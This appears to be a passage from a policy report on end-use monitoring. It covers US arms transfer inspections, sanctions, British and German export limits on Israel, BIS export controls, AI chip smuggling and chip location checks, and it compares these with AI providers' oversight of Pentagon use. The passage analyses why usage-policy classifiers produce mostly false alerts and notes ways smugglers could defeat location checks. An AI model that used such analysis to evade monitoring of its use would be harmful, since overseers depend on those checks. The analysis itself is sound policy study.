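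DSCA asks embassy staff to stay informed about how buyers use cluster munitions and white phosphorus in their operations, and to report any sign that a buyer is breaking the terms. The instructions do not explain how staff should get this information.

DSCA also sends teams from headquarters to check both the embassy staff and the buyer. It chooses countries based on the risk of diversion, the buyer's record, the types and quantities of weapons, and the stability of the region. The buyer learns of the visit well in advance. Advance notice has little effect on an inventory, since a country cannot easily replace missing missiles before the team arrives, but it would make misuse harder to catch. When intelligence or other reports suggest a violation, the agency's director can order a special assessment. Even then, the team's orders specify which weapons to inspect and where.

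### What auditors found

War makes it difficult even to count transferred weapons. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) found that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored weapons that Ukraine had received by June 2023, or 59 per cent by value. The auditors blamed a shortage of staff, restrictions on travel inside Ukraine and the lack, until December 2022, of any procedure for monitoring in a war zone. An overdue inventory does not mean that weapons were stolen, and the auditors did not examine whether any had been.

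The backlog then shrank quickly, partly because the United States let Ukraine's forces count their own weapons and report the results. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that by May 2024 inventories were overdue for 12 per cent of the weapons, worth $200 million. US staff resumed some inventories of their own, but the United States was also relying on its customer for evidence of compliance, much as NSO relies on logs from the agencies it investigates. The evaluation also found no inventory data for 30 per cent of the weapons that Ukraine had received from other countries through retransfers.

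*Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the closely monitored weapons in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into operations. The Pentagon's auditors, who published *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) on 17 December, said they were worried that adversaries might obtain American technology.

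State's investigations of suspected violations were no more thorough. Of the 53 cases still open on the Pentagon's tracker in February 2025, 23 had reached State more than three years earlier. GAO asked the responsible official about an allegation from 2020 that a terrorist organisation had obtained a US military vehicle, and he did not remember it. GAO also studied 12 incidents in detail. While these were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved. State accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included deadlines for investigations and written records of the findings.

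Two earlier cases that GAO examined did concern how recipients used American equipment. In 2018 Guatemalan forces drove jeeps donated by the Pentagon past the US embassy and the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, in what looked like intimidation. Embassy staff could see that misuse directly. Misuse in the Yemen war was harder to verify because the evidence lay at bomb sites that American officials could not visit. In 2022 GAO reported that the State Department could not show it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of American weapons in Yemen by Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, despite years of reports about airstrikes on civilians.

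### Turkey and Israel under sanction

The United States has occasionally punished an ally for how it used American weapons. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus with American arms after officers backed by Greece's military government had overthrown the island's president. Turkey argued that a 1960 treaty gave it the right to intervene. American law already limited the use of such weapons to purposes like self-defence and internal security. The Ford administration wanted to keep Turkey's cooperation and avoided formally finding that Turkey had broken these terms, so Congress imposed an arms embargo itself. Ford vetoed two versions before accepting a compromise that delayed the embargo, which took effect on 5 February 1975.

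Turkey did not withdraw from Cyprus, and that July it took control of American military installations on its territory, including listening posts that monitored the Soviet Union. Congress loosened the embargo within months and repealed it in 1978 at President Carter's urging, with Turkish troops still on the island. The episode shows that Congress can judge a violation when the president will not, but also that a buyer can retaliate if it controls something the seller badly needs.

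The Reagan administration used narrower sanctions against Israel. After Israel used American F-16s to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, the administration told Congress that a substantial violation might have occurred and held back deliveries of more F-16s for about two months. Israel later used American cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, in Lebanon, including in populated areas. In July 1982, the administration reported another possible violation, then suspended shipments of these munitions until 1988.

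Neither report led to a formal determination that would have made Israel ineligible for American arms. The 1982 ban was well targeted, because it withheld the weapon that had caused the complaint and left the rest of Israel's supply alone. But it could not affect the munitions Israel already had, and by its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel was firing cluster shells it had made itself as well as American ones. In January 2007 the State Department told Congress that Israel might have violated its agreements in that war too, but no comparable ban followed.

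### National Security Memorandum 20

On 8 February 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, which addressed obligations under the laws of war that section 4 leaves unclear. It required countries receiving weapons at US expense to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would use them in line with international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily restrict humanitarian aid that the United States supported. If an assurance came into doubt, the secretary of state had 45 days to recommend a response, ranging from a renewed assurance to a suspension of deliveries.

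On 10 May the administration sent Congress its first report, which covered Israel and six other countries in armed conflicts. Because Israel relied heavily on American weapons, the report found it "reasonable to assess" that its forces had used them in Gaza in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practices for protecting civilians. But officials said they lacked complete information about which weapons Israel had used in particular strikes. They accepted Israel's assurances as credible, and deliveries could continue.

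These two conclusions are barely compatible. An assurance concerns future conduct, so a government can believe a promise from a state that investigates its own soldiers even if some of them have broken the law. The finding also grouped illegal strikes with ones that only fell short of best practice, but Israel held most of the evidence that could have distinguished them. If a seller always interprets incomplete information in the buyer's favour, the buyer can protect its assurances by sharing little.

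The finding also came close to the wording of section 3(c), which requires State to report a substantial violation that "may have occurred". State made no such report. It could argue that Israel was still using the weapons for self-defence and that breaches of humanitarian law are not in themselves an unauthorised purpose. Critics could answer that self-defence must be "legitimate" and that the 1982 report concerned similar harm to civilians.

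In 2023 the State Department set up a process for examining individual reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials first establish whether an American weapon was involved, then assess possible violations and the policy consequences, and finally decide what to do. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the department had received nearly 500 reports about Israel's conduct in Gaza and that none had reached the final stage.

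The sanction Biden did impose depended on neither process. In early May 2024, days before the report, his administration held back a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs because it feared that Israel would use them in the crowded city of Rafah. It later released the smaller bombs, and President Trump released the larger ones in January 2025. The pause required no finding that Israel had done anything wrong, so there was none for Israel to contest or for Trump to reverse.

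The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. It did not need a vote in Congress because the memorandum was a presidential policy, not a statute. The conditions in the Arms Export Control Act still apply.

### The British and German restrictions on Israel

British ministers must refuse an export licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law. They need not prove that the buyer misused an earlier shipment. On 2 September 2024 the government found such a risk in Gaza and suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 export licences for Israel. It said it could not reach a firm judgement on Israel's conduct of the fighting, partly because it lacked reliable information about what Israel had targeted and why. Instead it based its finding on Israel's treatment of detainees and restrictions on aid,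 which outsiders could observe more easily.

The British government made an exception for parts for the F-35 fighter. British companies make about 15 per cent of each aircraft, and many of their parts go into a shared pool that supplies every country flying it. Ministers stopped parts going directly to Israel but still allowed them into the pool, which Israel could draw on. They accepted that Israel might use the aircraft to break humanitarian law, but argued that they could not keep British parts from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 fleet, which would weaken NATO and damage American confidence in Britain.

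Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the exception, and the High Court rejected its case on 30 June 2025. The judges held that whether Britain had to withdraw from a multinational defence programme was a question for ministers, who are "democratically accountable to Parliament and ultimately to the electorate". The Pentagon made a similar argument against Anthropic's limits. In Britain, the ruling allowed the government to find a clear risk of serious violations and still permit the exports, with little prospect that a court would overrule the decision.

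On 8 August 2025, after Israel announced its security cabinet's decision to take control of Gaza City, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany, Israel's second-largest arms supplier, would approve no further exports of military equipment that could be used in Gaza. Merz said Israel had a right to disarm Hamas and free the hostages, but he doubted that the planned offensive would achieve this. Members of his own party objected that he was letting down an ally at war.

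The halt applied only to new approvals, so it did not affect weapons Israel already held. Officials also had to guess where Israel would use each item, which is fairly easy for a submarine but hard for a tank engine that could go to Gaza or to the Lebanese border. On 24 November 2025, with a ceasefire in place since October, Germany lifted the halt and went back to judging each application separately. It never announced a finding that Israel had misused German weapons. A precautionary halt like this is as easy to lift as to impose, and much easier to impose than a sanction for a proven violation.

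### The power of spare parts

All these governments keep some influence after delivery because they can withhold spare parts and major repairs. How much this affects the buyer depends on its stocks and on whether anyone else can make the parts. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supporting the aircraft. Iran stripped some of them to repair others, smuggled in parts and learned to make its own. It kept a much smaller fleet flying for more than forty years. In 2007 the Pentagon began shredding its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

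Buyers also depend on sellers for software, and losing it can affect them faster than losing parts. The F-35 relies on data files that help it recognise enemy radars, and American facilities prepare these files for most foreign users. Without new files, the aircraft could still fly but would gradually become worse at identifying new threats. In March 2025, after the United States cut off intelligence to Ukraine, some European politicians worried that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office said that the aircraft has no "kill switch". Even if that is so, a country that depends on American parts and data has reason to worry about a long dispute.

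A supplier that withholds parts cannot choose which missions to stop. The same engine part keeps an aircraft flying whether it bombs a city or intercepts drones, so a government that withholds the part to stop the bombing also weakens its ally's defences. When parts go into a shared pool, a supplier may also be unable to cut off one country without disrupting supply to others, as Britain found with the F-35.

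Being cut off can also lead buyers to develop their own arms industries. During the US embargo of the 1970s, Turkey's forces struggled to maintain their American equipment. In 1975 Turkey founded Aselsan, a military electronics company, to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Turkey has since become a large arms exporter, and other countries now have to consider what it might refuse to sell them.

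## Export controls and checks on end use

When the United States sells a missile to another government, it is a party to the deal and can judge the buyer's conduct itself. But most dual-use exports are private sales, in which the government has no contract with the buyer. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American dual-use goods, software and technology, and some foreign products made with them. The regulations require the seller to make the first judgment, before shipping, about who the buyer is and what it will probably do with the product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can overrule that judgment and fine the company for getting it wrong.

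### What a seller has to know

Many products need an export licence because of what they are and where they are going. Part 744 of the regulations adds controls based on the use or the user, so a product that would otherwise need no licence may require one. For example, an ordinary laboratory pump needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) lists other controls on military uses in certain countries, military intelligence, supercomputers and advanced chips. The bureau explains that Americans may even need a licence for help that involves no controlled product, if they know it will support certain weapons or military intelligence work.

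The regulations define an exporter's knowledge to include "awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty. That awareness is inferred when a company disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells companies to start by looking for red flags. A buyer may refuse to say what the product is for, decline the usual installation and training, or have no obvious need for it, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says. Otherwise, it must ask questions, and it should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS if the answers leave it in doubt. The guidance also warns companies not to discourage customers from volunteering awkward information. An exporter that fails to ask can be fined, whereas Anthropic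 angered the Pentagon when an employee reportedly asked a contractor about a military raid.

Under export law, a seller may refuse any customer it distrusts, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can overrule its decision to approve one.

### Licences, letters and fines

A company that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, in 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. A licence can carry conditions, for example on who may use the product, where it must stay and what the parties must report. The exporter must pass these conditions on in writing to the parties they bind, so the buyer often learns the government's rules from the seller.

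BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular product, customer or destination now needs a licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip it had designed to stay within the existing limits. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The government could impose this requirement on one product without a public rulemaking. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the ordinary statute on public notice and court review of agency action, so a company that wants to challenge one in court is left mainly with constitutional claims.

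A seller that relies on its own reading of the rules can face a large penalty, as Seagate did. In 2020 the United States extended its controls to many foreign-made products destined for the Chinese company Huawei if they were made with certain American technology. Seagate's two main rivals stopped selling hard drives to Huawei, but Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives and shipped about 7.4 million of them, worth $1.1 billion, over the following year. BIS disagreed, and in April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which the agency estimated was more than twice the company's profit on the sales.

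In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $95 million for supplying chip-design tools to blacklisted Chinese parties. BIS describes the exports as critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. Sellers can also be liable for what happens after delivery. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who heads enforcement at BIS, cites a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies inside the destination country.

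The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters told Congress that this was too little to deter violators. Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million, over illegal sales of chip-making equipment, which implies that the sales were worth about $126 million. Seagate's penalty was large but came to little more than a quarter of the value of the drives.

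### An end-use check, step by step

Fines depend on someone discovering what happened to the product. BIS sends officers abroad to find out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus and describes the process in detail.

Analysts in the United States first choose what to check, using shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. The auditors interviewed all eight specialists who had selected the checks. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most did not say they used the agency's own targeting guide. The analysts searched millions of records largely by hand.

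BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and works with the American embassy to arrange the visit. In China, the commerce ministry schedules the visits and its officials attend them.

Before BIS decides on an application, a pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer looks for the delivered product and checks that the buyer is using it as intended, which goes further than the Pentagon's usual inspections of exported weapons. However, the officer sees only what the product is doing on the day of an announced visit. A machine tool bolted to the floor and surrounded by half-finished car parts gives some idea of its normal work. But a computer server looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or simulating a warhead, and its owner can switch between the two in minutes.

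After the check, the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Supervisors often had little evidence for their decisions, because in 111 of the 157 cases the auditors reviewed, the agency's main database lacked supporting records such as shipping documents or photographs.

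An unfavourable rating should lead to an investigation, and either adverse rating should put the buyer on an internal watch list. The auditors found that BIS had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and had taken almost two years to add one of the others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 of the 2025 checks took place before a licence decision. BIS therefore approves the great majority of buyers from paperwork and visits some of them later.

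Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. According to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), there were only 11 of these officers as of 2025, which would mean about three visits a week for each of them. Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* that by July 2026 the agency had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65. Other American officials do some of the remaining checks. GAO questioned whether staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote exports, were qualified and impartial enough to check on exported firearms.

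### What happens when a check is refused

When Italy refused to let Paragon look for evidence of misuse, the company could only end its contract. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can respond to a refusal by using three lists to cut the buyer off from other American suppliers as well.

| List | Usual reason for listing | Effect on sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list (internal) | An unfavourable or unverified check | BIS looks harder at future licence applications |
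| Unverified List (public) | BIS could not confirm that the buyer is genuine | No licence exceptions; the buyer must sign a statement before receiving goods that need no licence |
| Entity List (public) | The buyer's activities threaten US security or foreign policy | A licence for some or all controlled products, which BIS often presumes it will deny |

A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listed company can ask to be removed, but the American firms that want to sell to it have no vote.

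For years, a foreign government could protect its companies from scrutiny by not scheduling end-use checks. On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List.

China condemned the American restrictions announced that day but began to allow more visits. In December 2022 BIS removed more than two dozen Chinese parties from the Unverified List after successful checks, and moved nine Russian parties whose government had not cooperated to the Entity List. BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties in August 2023, and China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision. However, Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS had put 31 parties in China on the Unverified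 List in 2023 because the checks had not been scheduled in time.

Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the new policy. The figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The deadlines probably explain much of the increase, although China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter. The number fell to 174 in 2024.

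These checks covered about one in every 10,000 American exports to China and Hong Kong. That ratio makes the programme look weaker than it is because, as BIS pointed out in response to the earlier audit, most exports are harmless or outside its authority. BIS has less excuse for failing to carry out 23 of the 642 checks it approved over five years. Its managers learned of these failures only from the auditors.

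Under these deadlines, a Chinese manufacturer that has done nothing wrong can also lose its American suppliers because a ministry in Beijing did not schedule a visit. That gives the company a reason to press the ministry for one, which may be why the policy worked. But the threat depends on the United States being willing to use the Entity List. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China announced broad controls on rare earths less than two weeks later, and after a summit in Busan that autumn, both sides suspended their new measures for a year. Legis1 reported in 2026 that BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months, which critics blamed on trade diplomacy with Beijing. A ministry that expects no further listings has less reason to schedule a check by the deadline.

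### Buyers who accept inspection in advance

Since 2007 BIS has approved some foreign buyers as Validated End Users, which lets sellers ship to them without applying for an individual licence each time. BIS examines the buyer once and approves it to receive certain products at certain sites. In return, the buyer accepts limits on how it uses them, keeps records and agrees in advance to on-site reviews by American officials.

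This arrangement settles the question of access before any dispute, and a buyer that refuses access would lose a valuable privilege. But good conduct does not guarantee that the privilege will last. In September 2025 BIS announced that it was revoking this status for foreign-owned chip factories in China, including plants run by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS did not accuse these companies of misusing the status, but in its annual report it describes the status as a "loophole" that had let chip-making equipment flow to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories without licences.

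In October 2024, BIS let data centres outside China and other arms-embargoed countries use a similar route. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* says the aim was to get AI chips and related equipment to trusted operators quickly. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators may have to give BIS details of their customers and security measures, and the host government must assure the United States that the technology will be safe. Because a data centre's purpose is to let other people use its computers, BIS has to judge the operator's customers as well as the operator.

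### AI chips for China and the Gulf

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, after previously presuming that it would deny them. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires an exporter to show that:

- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and American customers will not face delays;
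- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. The laboratory can determine what a chip can do, but not how it will be used. Once the chips arrive, the Chinese buyer is the one that sees who is using them, and it has to turn away its own customers to satisfy a foreign government.

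Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

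In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them in full. BIS's annual report mentions "strong security conditions" without listing any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether American officials may inspect the data centres without notice, or what would make them stop deliveries.

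### Smuggling and location checks

Smugglers avoid these conditions altogether. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida alleged that four people had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. In a much larger case, federal agents on 1 October 2026 arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

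The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a Super Micro co-founder, with conspiring to send the servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. If that is true, an end-use check helped the smugglers by giving the buyer a clean record while the real servers were elsewhere.

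The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced further charges on 8 December. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), prosecutors allege that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. These allegations are not proof of guilt.

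One proposed remedy is to have the chips help reveal where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Servers in several places can narrow the area further. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot fake a nearby location by making the signal travel faster. The smuggler could still try to steal the chip's secret key and use another machine to reply in its place.

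*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that this method is feasible at a "non-trivial cost". The method would give inspectors leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the report warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The report recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS requires one, and combining location checks with physical inspections.

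Bills in Congress, including the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that can show roughly where its chips are. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. Location checks can work without any ability to switch off a chip, but a foreign buyer may find it hard to verify that a chip has no such ability.

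### Using the chips from abroad

A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not that a company in Shanghai is using it over the internet. The older licence rules dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them, so Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals.

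Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that work together as one system count as a single site, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work among them.

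The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local hospitals and later rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence even if the original seller did nothing wrong. Operators that already provided such services must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States.

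Although the rule carries BIS's name, the agency did not decide its contents alone. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

Data centre operators have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses. They can learn both from company records and their own bills, without reading customers' data. The exception for commercial recommender systems is harder to apply because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. An operator that rents thousands of chips to a Chinese retailer may have to rely on the retailer's word that it is using them to recommend products and not to train a language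 model. If the operator has reason to doubt this, it has to investigate or apply for a licence and let BIS decide.

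## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases. Its last column counts informal requests to reconsider as well as lawsuits.

| Case | Who writes the rule | Who sees the use | Who decides | What can be stopped | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic, until the Pentagon demanded all lawful uses | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon in practice | Supply of the next model | Months | Anthropic, against its exclusion |
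| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Both, mostly by reference to existing law | The Pentagon; OpenAI sees requests | The Pentagon first; OpenAI through its filters | One request or the whole service | At once | Not published |
| Google and the Pentagon | Both, with "any lawful" use as the baseline | The Pentagon; Google's view is unclear | The Pentagon | Little, since Google adjusts filters on request | Unclear | Not published |
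| AI vendors and civilian agencies | GSA, and vendors where their terms don't conflict | The agency; vendor staff within limits | The agency first | The agency can suspend the model; the vendor must keep working | At once, for the agency | The vendor, by filing a claim |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft | The unit; Microsoft sees business records | Microsoft | Storage and AI services | 50 days after publication | The ministry, to Microsoft |
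| Cellebrite and Serbia | Cellebrite | The police; Amnesty, from the phones | Cellebrite | Use of the extraction tool | 71 days after publication | No known procedure |
| Paragon and Italy | Paragon, by contract | Italy's intelligence services | Disputed | The spyware contract | About a week, on one account | No known procedure |
| NSO and its customers | NSO, by contract | The customer, which supplies logs | NSO | Access to Pegasus | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
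| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX; unclear for Starshield | Ukraine's army; SpaceX sees place and speed | SpaceX or, reportedly, the White House | Service by area, speed or terminal | Minutes | Nobody formally |
| US satellite imagery | The US government | The operator knows the buyer but not later users | A cabinet secretary, or the operator after a request | Taking or releasing images | At once, after an order | Nobody, against an order |
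| US arms transfers | Congress and the sale agreement | The buyer; US officials count stocks | The State Department, the president or Congress | Further sales, deliveries and parts | Weeks to years | The buyer, through diplomacy |
| British and German arms exports to Israel | Each government | Israel | Ministers | Some or all new licences; in Britain, some existing ones | Days in Germany, months in Britain | Campaigners, in British courts |
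| US export controls | Congress and BIS | The buyer; BIS during a visit | The seller first; BIS can overrule it | Shipments from all American sellers | Months; years for fines | A listed buyer, to a committee of officials |

In almost every case, the customer knows far more about the use than anyone else who might judge it. Microsoft had invoices and emails, SpaceX has a terminal's position and speed, and the Pentagon's inspectors have a count of the missiles in a depot. Serbia is the main exception, because the people under surveillance had the evidence on their phones and could give them to Amnesty's laboratory. If an agency buys a person's location records and searches them with an AI model, the search leaves no trace on the phone, so the person has nothing to hand over.

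How fast a seller can act depends mostly on how it delivers the product. This is partly why OpenAI calls its limits "more enforceable" than those in Anthropic's original contract, but OpenAI still has to work out which uses to stop.

Judging uses one by one is slow and expensive, and both sellers and customers have avoided it. Microsoft disabled services without opening a file. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he chose what the D.C. Circuit called "a clean break" over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by the Pentagon's main contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

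Appeals tend to come after the cut-off. The D.C. Circuit treated any failure to warn Anthropic in advance as harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. That refusal came three months after Anthropic's exclusion. People subjected to a prohibited use have even fewer chances to object. Al-Haq got a British court to hear its case against arms exports, but lost.

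### Why most alerts are false

An AI provider that can read requests may still lack the information it needs to identify prohibited uses. Suppose, for illustration, that customers run one million sessions a day and 20 of them break the usage policy. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other sessions would flag 19 violations and about 1,000 permitted sessions.

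The classifier flags 19 of the 20 violations and about 1,000 of the 999,980 permitted sessions, so less than 2 per cent of its alerts are real. It wrongly flags only about one permitted session in 1,000, but permitted sessions outnumber violations by about 50,000 to one. For half the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one permitted session in 50,000.

Someone then has to find the 19. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 255 hours, or a full working day for 32 people. For classified work, all 32 would need security clearances.

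Reviewers would also need facts that are not in the session. Suppose an analyst asks the model to list everyone who called a certain number and where each of them lives. The reviewer cannot tell from the request whether a court issued a warrant or whether the callers are Americans. The agency knows both but may classify that information. A second classifier would not help much, because it would read the same text without those facts.

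Grouping alerts by account would help more. At the assumed error rate, an office that runs 1,000 sessions a day would produce one false alert a day on average. If all 19 real alerts came from that office, it would stand out. However, an office that lawfully tracks foreign suspects all day would stand out too, because its requests resemble prohibited ones. The provider would know which office to ask, but would still have to rely on that office's answer.

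The customer lacks information as well. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* uses the term "audit asymmetry" for a military's difficulty in reconstructing why a supplier's model refused a request or changed an answer. The supplier may know why its filter blocked the analyst, and the agency knows whether the analyst was doing anything wrong, so they need each other's information to settle the matter.

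### When the threat of a penalty deters

A seller or a government that cannot examine every use may still deter violations by checking a few and punishing those it finds. A customer that simply weighs expected gains against expected losses will obey the rule if

p × d × F > G

where p is the chance of a check, d the chance that a check detects the violation, F the penalty and G the gain from breaking the rule. Take p = 0.02 and d = 0.5, again as illustrative numbers. The customer then gets caught once in a hundred violations, so the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain.

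Few penalties are that large. The maximum civil fine under US export law is normally twice the value of the transaction. With the same p and d, the expected fine is 2 per cent of the transaction's value, so it deters only a company that expects to gain less than that. Export controls probably deter more than the fine alone would, because BIS can also cut a buyer off from other American suppliers and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

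A larger penalty cannot make up for inspectors who check for the wrong thing. If the Pentagon's inspectors visit a depot every year but only count missiles, d is close to zero for a missile that the buyer fired at a forbidden target. The formula also assumes that the penalty always follows detection. If officials punish only one detected violation in ten, the penalty in the example must exceed 1,000 times the gain. Given how seldom the State Department reports arms violations to Congress, one in ten may not be too pessimistic.

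Long-running programmes are easier to deter than single acts. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent a day, a customer that breaks the rule every day has an even chance of being caught within 69 days. Unit 8200 reportedly stored calls on Azure for about three years, which gave insiders plenty of time to talk. An analyst who searches a database once is much less likely to be caught.

In Anthropic's case, p was little more than the chance of a leak, and the penalty was losing a future model that the Pentagon could replace with a rival's. The gain is also hard to express in money. Officials who believe that a search will prevent an attack are unlikely to give it up over a commercial penalty. They may worry more that an inspector general or a court will find out and their own careers will suffer, so internal rules can deter individual officials even when the contract does not deter their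 department.

### When a seller should carry out its threat

A seller that suspects a violation also has to decide whether to act on the suspicion. A simple rule is to halt the service if

q × H > (1 − q) × W + R

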